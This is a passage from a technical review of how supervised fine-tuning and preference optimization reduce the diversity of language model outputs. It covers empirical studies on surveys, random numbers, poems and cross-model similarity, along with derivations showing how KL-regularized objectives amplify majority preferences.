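A ratio (R) of 1 means the model is as varied as the target. If the target gives four answers 25% each and the model gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, R is about 3.8. If we swap the two distributions, R is about 0.27, and the model is over-dispersed. For programs, exact matches are rare, so R uses average structural similarity instead of the chance of a match.

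They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen, on human answers to three large social surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets could initially reduce diversity. One Qwen model began close to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning on the US General Social Survey raised its ratio to 2.22. This left it with less than half its original effective variety, even though the human answers it was trained on had not become any narrower.

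Their analysis explains how this can happen. Averaged over repeated training runs on different samples, the gap between model and target is

E[R] − 1 = (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)) / C(p)

where p is the target distribution and b is the average error in the model's probability for each answer. Variance between runs always makes a model look narrower. Suppose the truth is 50/50, half of the runs produce 60/40 and the other half 40/60. The runs are right on average, but two draws from any one of them match 52% of the time. The last term can be negative, and then the model may be too varied. That happens when a model starts with its probability spread widely and has not yet learned which answers are common. Small transformers trained from scratch on an artificial language showed this over-dispersion when they had very little data, and most of those trained on more data were too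 narrow.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's and the target's chances of a match differ by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from target to model, the quantity that SFT minimizes. If this divergence falls to 0.01 nats, the two chances differ by no more than 0.1. A model that fits its data closely therefore has roughly the diversity of that data, and a large loss of diversity at SFT means that either the data were narrow or the fit was poor. The guarantee is useful for survey answers but weak for long text. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and the bound is then uninformative because it exceeds 1, the most that two probabilities can differ.

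These results compare models with people rather than with a base model, so they do not contradict the Olmo 3 figures. If a base model is more varied than the people it should imitate, a tuned model could lose half of that variety and match the human level. The results also do not test preference tuning, since the additional training was all SFT on human data.

The evidence that existing models are over-dispersed is also weaker than the evidence for collapse. It comes from programming problems, on which both Qwen models were more varied than people before the additional fine-tuning. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may have come from programs that did not work.

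### Whether tuning only removes bad answers

The same doubt applies to base models, because much of their variety may be wrong answers, which differ more than right ones do.

On six tasks, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the diversity loss comes from removing errors, using separate scores for all outputs and for correct ones. If the embedding distance falls by 0.10 over all outputs and by 0.06 over correct ones, they attribute 60% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and 40% to removing errors. By this measure, narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss on IFEval (instructions with checkable format requirements), 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval.

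So the objection holds for HumanEval but not for most of the loss on IFEval and mathematics. An IFEval answer counts as correct if it meets the stated requirements, even if it is otherwise poor, so some of that 83% may still be the removal of bad text. On HumanEval, the embeddings may miss differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead, Think's solutions looked fairly uniform, with an average distance of 0.53. The base and RL-Zero models have a value of 0.89, but it comes from MBPP, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

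The split may understate the narrowing in mathematics. On GSM8K, about 8 or 9 of the base model's 16 answers are correct, compared with about 15 of Think's. A Vendi score tends to rise with the number of outputs, which should favour Think. Yet the base model's correct answers still score 1.7, while those of the tuned models score between 1.3 and 1.6 across most of the tasks. The difference is real but modest, and even the base model has few distinct ways to solve a grade-school problem.

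Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured how many different usable outputs someone gets from a fixed number of samples. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify only the form of the input, for example a list of entries with four numbers each, and let the model decide what the program does. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs. For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

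The table compares SFT models with preference-tuned models from the same families, built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each number is an effect size, the difference in diversity between the two groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the preference-tuned models were more diverse.

| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Semantic diversity, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |

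Preference tuning reduces diversity on the first measure but increases it on the second, because tuned models produce many more usable outputs. Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs only, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. The base model writes 8 that work, and 7 of those do different things. The tuned model writes 28 that work, and 14 of those do different things. The tuned model produces twice as many distinct working programs, even though half of its working programs are repeats.

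The reversal may look stronger than it is because of how the scores combine quality and variety. For stories, the score for a pair is the quality of one story times the quality of the other times their dissimilarity. Two stories with quality 0.4 and dissimilarity 0.6 score 0.096, while two with quality 0.8 and dissimilarity 0.3 score 0.192, twice as high despite being half as varied. For programs, the pairwise formula counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 broken programs and 16 identical working ones would score 0.52, and one that wrote 29 broken programs and 3 identical working ones would score 0.18, though each produced only one distinct working program. Shypula and colleagues also define a count of distinct valid programs, which avoids this problem.

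Repetition among good answers matters when someone can draw many samples and reliably tell good answers from bad. They can then discard the bad answers, so repetition becomes the limit. With only a few samples and no way to check them, the tuned model is the better choice. On HumanEval, for example, Olmo 3 Think solves 87.7% of the problems on the first try and Olmo 3 Instruct solves 81.2%, but with 16 tries Instruct reaches 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

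Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 16, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. A set of algebra problems gives a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% on it. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as the Think model's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Voting made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. When a model's most common answer is the misconception, taking more samples makes voting more likely to select it.

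## Sameness in answers and creative writing

When users ask for a joke, a film recommendation or an opinion, which a program cannot check for correctness, they notice lost diversity as replies that all sound alike. Researchers have found this sameness within single models, between models from different companies, in the range of views that models express, and in texts that people write with a model's help. Only some of these studies compare a model before and after preference tuning, so many cannot show whether tuning is the cause.

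### One model repeating itself

*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 prompts, of which 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT and 100 from the researchers. The researchers tested 20 tuned models. In ten answers to each prompt, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies printed in the paper. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars.

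As a group, the eight researchers gave more varied answers than most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at one institution. But this compares a group of people with a single model. One person asked the same question eight times would probably name the same car each time, and *NoveltyBench* leaves open whether a model should behave like one person or a population.

Smaller models often gave more varied answers. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the count fell from 5.66 distinct answers for the 2-billion-parameter model to 3.03 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had the highest count, 6.74, but it scored only 2.81 out of 10 for useful variety, below GPT-4o's 3.27, which means many of its extra answers were poor. The benchmark includes no base models, so it cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from the effects of size or pretraining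 data.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, came closer to isolating the effect of tuning. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions: Meta's own Llama-Instruct and three checkpoints from Tulu 3, an open training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

In one experiment, each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 7. The chi-squared statistic, which here measures departure from an even distribution, was about ten times as high or more for most tuned models as for the base models. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, a number people also favour when picking at random. Since 7 was already the base models' most common answer, tuning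 seems to have amplified an existing preference.

West and Potts raised each tuned 8B model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the numbers it produced were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the added probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

When the models produced ten random numbers in one reply, their overall counts became more even, and three of the tuned 70B models came closer to uniform than the base model. They did so largely by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base models also most often produced three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none.

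Predictability directly hurts a model's performance in games. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's next-move probabilities and countered the most likely move. In a second game, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

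| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

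The base models did best in every column, but two features of the set-up may have helped them. The base models received a bare instruction, sometimes reworded, while the tuned models received a chat template, which Yun and colleagues found can reduce diversity by itself. The program also predicted moves from the first token of a reply, which may work less well against base models because their replies are less regular in format. Neither problem affects the comparison between Tulu's stages, because those models share a template. DPO lowered the score in all four columns, by between 9 and 36 points, so the Tulu results are good evidence that preference tuning makes a model more predictable than SFT alone does. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little, as in Olmo 3.

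Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, found that DPO can make the content of a model's answers less diverse even when the training preferences are unrelated to that content. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They then trained the model with DPO, preferring any answer in the required format to any answer that broke it. This rule favoured no name, city or occupation over another, but the answers still became less diverse. Diversity fell more when the model generated the training pairs during training than when the pairs came from a fixed set.

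West and Potts had the 70B models write four-line poems. Crowdworkers compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness or overall preference in separate tasks. Each contest had 15 poems on one topic, five each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the complete Tulu model. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and never the most pleasant. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, but its poems had the lowest median rank for overall preference.

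Preference for a poem correlated modestly with its pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with its originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore reward pleasantness but not originality. The contests were small, with 720 comparisons in total, and a model needed only one outstanding poem to win. Ten of the 15 poems in each contest came from tuned models with similar styles, which may have made the base model's poems stand out. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with the word "Softly", and three of its five about coffee began with "Rich aroma fills the air".

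### Different models giving similar answers

Asking several models may add little variety, because different models can give similar answers to the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 100 open-ended requests from a collection of 26,000 that real users had sent to a chatbot. They drew 50 answers to each request from more than 70 models and reported 25 of these models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

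Different models sometimes used identical wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a line of iPhone cases with the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models returned the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both come from the same company. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight different models on average.

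Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They used 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 open-weight models, and 750 new ones from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

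The labels did not support the second group. Among the original answers, 90.2% used a river metaphor, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. Among the newer models' answers, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. An answer with several metaphors can count more than once. If anything, this correction makes the answers look more concentrated, since one metaphor dominates instead of two. The newer models' less common metaphors came largely from replies that offered a list. Among the 617 replies that gave one metaphor rather than a list, 85.1% used a river.

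However, time was an unusually favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance, including love, travel and the internet, and outputs about time were the least diverse, as measured by average similarity within each model.

Their more serious objection concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, but noted that it was not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar by that standard even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs using a language model's labels and, separately, by clustering the embeddings.

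| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |

Two different ideas would therefore be expected to have a similarity of about 0.7. The figures of 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of models range from almost no excess similarity to a moderate amount. For answers from the same model, Schaeffer and colleagues still found an excess. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of response pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but its chart appears to plot averages for each request, which would not be comparable with individual pairs.

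The stricter baseline may also be too strict. It comes from models' answers, so if all models write about a topic in the same style, that shared style raises the baseline and hides some of the sameness. Only human answers to the same requests would settle this, and neither paper has them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Without human answers, it is unclear whether the river metaphor shows a fault in the models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that reproduced human writing faithfully might also use the metaphor very often.

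The count of eight models also lacks a baseline, because nobody has measured what 25 different human writers would produce. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if each of the 25 models had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable, so eight is closer to the first case.

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether different models give similar answers because of pretraining data, tuning, memorization or training on other models' outputs, and their main comparison included no base models. Preference tuning can narrow each model's answers without making different models agree. If one model always names Paris as the best city to visit and another always names Rome, neither varies its answer, but the two never match. For both to name Paris, they must have a common influence, such as similar preference data or a favourite that their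 base models already shared. The random-number results fit a favourite shared by the base models, whose most common number was also 7. The direct test would be to run the same requests on several companies' models before and after tuning and compare how similar the models are at each stage.

Jiang and colleagues did study one part of the tuning process, the models that score answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. Scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less with the average human rating when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, tuning will favour that answer even though it is no better. However, the drop in correlation is weaker evidence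 of inaccurate scoring than it seems, because selecting answers of similar quality leaves less variation in the human ratings to predict. This lowers the correlation even if the reward model is as accurate as before.

### A narrower range of views and concepts

Some researchers use language models to stand in for people in surveys and psychology experiments. This works only if the simulated people differ from one another in the way real people do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested for this by comparing the variation within each simulated person with the variation across the simulated population.

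The distinction matters because a simulated population can look varied even when its members are all the same. If 100 simulated people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, 50 of them might always answer yes and the other 50 always no. The same split could also occur if all 100 were identical and each answered at random.

In two domains with detailed human data, Murthy and colleagues found that no model matched human diversity, and that preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than counterparts with only instruction tuning. Comparing the two kinds of model isolates the effect of preference tuning better than comparing models with humans alone. The gap between the instruction-tuned models and people must have another source, which could be pretraining, SFT or the way the prompts set up each simulated person.

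*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) instead compares a model's output with its source data, and defines generative monoculture as a narrowing from the data to the output on a given task. For example, if a third of the book reviews in the data were negative but only a tenth of the model's reviews were, the model would have narrowed the range of opinion. The researchers found this narrowing in both text and code and had difficulty reducing it. But such narrowing could occur at any stage of training, and the researchers did not have the models' full training sets. They also had to choose which attributes to measure, such as sentiment, and a different choice could give a different result.

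Findings about opinions may not apply to other tasks, since some of the tuned models that Skobelev and colleagues tested gave more varied answers to programming problems than people did.

### Whether a prompt can bring other views back

A narrow default does little harm if users can easily override it. For example, a model could usually suggest recipes with meat, as long as it stops when a user mentions being vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training a model towards one view also makes it worse at following instructions to express another. The paper calls the concentration of ordinary answers on one view "default collapse" and the weaker response to instructions "steerability loss".

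Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They used SFT to train a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 for each side of six values, which gave 12 training runs per model. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training data, along with a third of the questions on other subjects.

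Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more gradually. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions in both directions, so a model that guessed would pass about a quarter of the time. The final Llama model scored near zero because it chose the trained side whatever the instruction. Steerability also fell with DPO and RLHF, and fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. The effect extended to work and family questions, which the models had never trained on.

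Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognize the opposing view. They described one side of a value and asked the models which of the two actions matched it. Performance on this task fell at a similar rate to steerability, and steering rarely worked when recognition failed. They attribute most of the loss of steerability to models failing to recognize the opposing view, and only a small share to models recognizing the right answer but not giving it.

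However, training had taught the models to pick the same side in every multiple-choice question, and the recognition test was also multiple-choice. A model that had learned to pick the individualist option would fail the test even if it retained the concept of collectivism. Two other results support this simpler explanation. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still write arguments for it, though further training reduced that ability too. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama model on correct answers to recognition questions, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default mostly remained. This quick recovery suggests that the model had retained the knowledge but stopped using it, though they acknowledge that the recovery may also reflect the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

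The experiment isolates the effect of one-sided training, but SFT produced the same losses, so the effect is not specific to preference tuning. The training data was also far more uniform than the data companies use for their assistants, so the experiment does not measure how steerable those assistants are. *NoveltyBench* gives a more encouraging result for deployed models, though on an easier task. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro for a different answer each time, with the earlier answers in view, all three gave answers about as varied as those of the eight people.

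### People who write with models

A model's narrow output can also make human writing more similar. Suppose half of all writers take their main idea from the same model. Then in a quarter of all pairs of writers, both took their idea from it. If the model offers four ideas equally often, about 6% of all pairs get the same idea from it. If it offers one idea 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, the share rises to about 24%. Using different models would help only if the most common idea differed from model to model.

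Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether tuning affects the diversity of what people write with a model. People wrote argumentative essays with the base model GPT-3, with InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues' tuned version of GPT-3) or without any model. Essays by different people became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. The text people wrote themselves did not become less diverse, so the loss came mainly from the model's suggestions.

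Both groups had a model's help, so having an assistant cannot by itself explain the difference. Tuning remains the most likely cause, but it may have worked partly by making the suggestions more useful. InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3, and people may accept more text from a model whose suggestions are better. Essays could then become more alike even if the two models' suggestions were equally varied. InstructGPT had also been through both SFT and preference tuning, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Both models are now several years old.

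Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, compared short stories by writers who could get ideas from a language model with stories by writers who worked alone. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though this made the collection of stories less varied.

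*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found a similar trade-off in brainstorming. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people using another creativity tool, but different users' ideas were less distinct from one another.

Neither study compared a tuned model with its base model. Any shared source of ideas might have a similar effect, such as a book of story prompts if every writer used the same page.

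## Why preference optimization concentrates probability

Preference tuning can narrow a model's outputs even if the reward model is accurate and training works as intended. The KL-regularized objective has a known solution, which at common settings gives most of the probability to a few answers. Biases in the preference data and side effects of training can narrow the outputs further. These mechanisms are specific to RLHF, DPO and similar methods, so they do not explain the diversity models lose during SFT.

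### The optimal distribution

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so we can move it inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log { π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

The terms in square brackets are positive but do not sum to 1. If we call their sum Z and divide each term by it, we get a probability distribution:

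π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

β log Z is the same for every π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The optimal probability of an answer is therefore its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the reference model gives two texts equal probability, and one is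 90% likely to be inoffensive and the other 45%, π* makes the first text twice as probable as the second. With β = 0.1, π* makes it 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable, as if the same evidence had been counted ten times.

Korbak and colleagues use this Bayesian reading to explain why the KL penalty helps. Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible text. With the penalty, training approximates a full distribution, which they credit for the fluency and diversity that tuned models keep. But a Bayesian update can end in near-certainty if the evidence is strong enough, and β sets the strength of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings like β.

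### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Comparing two answers removes Z from the formula:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

A difference in reward adds to the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so the odds grow exponentially with that difference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two answers have equal reference probabilities, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.001. The answer with the higher reward becomes e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other.

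Preference optimization also concentrates probability when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a preference equal the exponential of the reward gap, so an accurate reward model gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of A over B are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so A gets about 98% of their combined probability.

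The table shows A's optimal share for other majorities, again with an even reference.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this as a general proposition. If a share p of raters prefers y to the only alternative, then

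π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β)

Developers reportedly set β typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. This assumes that the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward.

The proposition applies to more than disagreements about values. When two synonyms fit a sentence equally well, raters may split almost evenly, but a model at the optimum could use one of them nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues also give the example of a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. If only the less popular technique works, a tuned model may fail on every attempt.

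They blame the KL penalty for this loss because its single coefficient, β, sets the reward for both entropy and answers that the reference already makes likely, as the identity in the opening section shows. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from the reference therefore also lowers the reward for entropy. Removing the penalty would not prevent the loss, since A would then get 100% of the probability.

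Amplifying a majority can also be useful. In the HH-RLHF preference dataset, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If one answer is better and the minority votes are mistakes, a model that nearly always gives the majority answer is more accurate than one that reproduces the split. The formula amplifies the majority in both cases, whether raters disagree because of error or because of real differences in taste, since the reward model receives both as vote shares.

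Two-answer examples also exaggerate the effect on open-ended requests. Suppose the reference model gives 100 answers equal probability, and 60% of raters prefer answer A to any one of the others. At β = 0.1, A is still 58 times as likely as each other answer, but the other 99 together have 63% of the probability. At β = 0.05, A's share rises to 97%.

DPO has the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

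r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so log Z cancels, leaving the DPO loss. If 60% of comparisons favour A, the average loss is lowest when the logistic function of β times the change in A's log-odds equals 0.6. At β = 0.1, the log-odds must rise by 4.05 nats, which again moves an even split to 98%. But if a pair appears only once in the data, one response wins 100% of the observed comparisons. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the winner's log-odds rise, so no finite increase is optimal.

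### Preference collapse

In the first column of the table, β = 1 solves the problem only because the reference in that example is even. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that an uneven reference can pull the tuned model away from the raters' preferences. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the reference odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose the reference gives A 90% and B 10%, but 60% of raters prefer B. The odds of A are then 9 × 2/3 = 6, so the tuned model gives A about 86%, even though most raters prefer B.

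If the reference model gives A 99.9%, the tuned model gives it 99.85%, so the raters' majority preference for B has almost no effect. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", an answer's probability after tuning approaches 0 or 1 as its reference probability does. This happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

Lowering β reduces the influence of the reference model but also gives more weight to the majority preference. In the 90/10 example, β = 0.1 reverses the result and gives B about 86%. A formula from GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the two answers are equally likely at only one value of β, here 0.18. That value depends on the pair's rewards and reference probabilities, so no single β balances every pair in a dataset.

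Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to test whether real reference models are this lopsided. The reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

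This evidence is weaker for opinions than for exact texts. If two 200-token responses differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other, even if both make the same point. A minority view can be worded in many ways, so its total probability may be substantial even when each wording is rare. The comparison therefore does not establish that these models had lost minority views.

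The reference model also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy alone, OPT-1.3B had trouble producing natural sentences. The perplexity of its outputs, which measures how improbable their tokens are, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the reward reflects how familiar the text is, as well as what raters value in an answer. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share these tendencies, preference data will favour conventional answers over unusual ones of the same quality.

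Zhang and colleagues use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Inserting this into the formula for π* gives an extra factor of exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore

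π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution as lowering the temperature does, except that it acts on whole responses. If α equals β, γ is 2, and four equally useful answers with reference probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would end up with 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. Because typicality acts as a tiebreaker, it should have the most influence on jokes, stories and other tasks with many equally good answers.

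To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned the higher likelihood was usually rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

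The estimate α = 0.57 can't be combined directly with β = 0.1, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the estimate uses the average per token. Ignoring this difference would give γ = 6.7, a very strong effect. For 200-token responses, α must be divided by 200, which reduces γ to about 1.03. For a five-token answer, γ would be about 2.1, assuming the estimate holds for such short texts. A small exponent can still matter when responses differ a lot. Being one standard deviation more typical raised the odds of winning by a factor of 1.42, which becomes a factor of 33 at β = 0.1.

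The estimate may also reflect more than a preference for familiar text. Clear, well-organized writing is probably both more likely under a base model and more helpful, and equal correctness ratings do not control for clarity. In a second test on four preference datasets, five base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. This test has the same weakness because it did not match responses on quality. One of the datasets also used GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

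If raters are biased toward conventional answers, more data will not remove the bias. As Skobelev and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work, a reward model that estimates raters' preferences perfectly will reproduce this bias too.

Typicality bias cannot explain every case. In the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO reduced the variety of names, cities and occupations even though the preferences depended only on the format of the answer. The optimal distribution cannot explain this result either, because it preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, so the cause must arise during training.

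### Answers that get ahead early

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu analyse how probabilities change during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They consider a model with one adjustable logit per answer. An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. When training follows the gradient of expected reward, each logit rises at a rate of p × a, and the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

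p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The current probabilities p_i and p_j appear in this rate because a model produces its likely answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. If two answers have equal, positive advantages, the more common one gains probability faster, which widens its lead and makes it gain faster still.

Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, a wrong answer has the remaining 50%, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so their logits rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer falls to 1%, the split between the two correct answers goes from 60/40 to about 83/17, even though their rewards are equal.

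The paper describes this process as exponential and inevitable, but in the example the drift slows down as the wrong answer disappears, because both advantages shrink towards zero. If every answer earned the same reward from the start, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

The answer that becomes dominant can depend on which answers the model happens to sample early in training. If an algorithm samples eight responses per prompt, an answer with a 5% probability will be missing from the batch about two-thirds of the time. When it is missing, other correct answers gain probability, which makes it even less likely to appear in the next batch.

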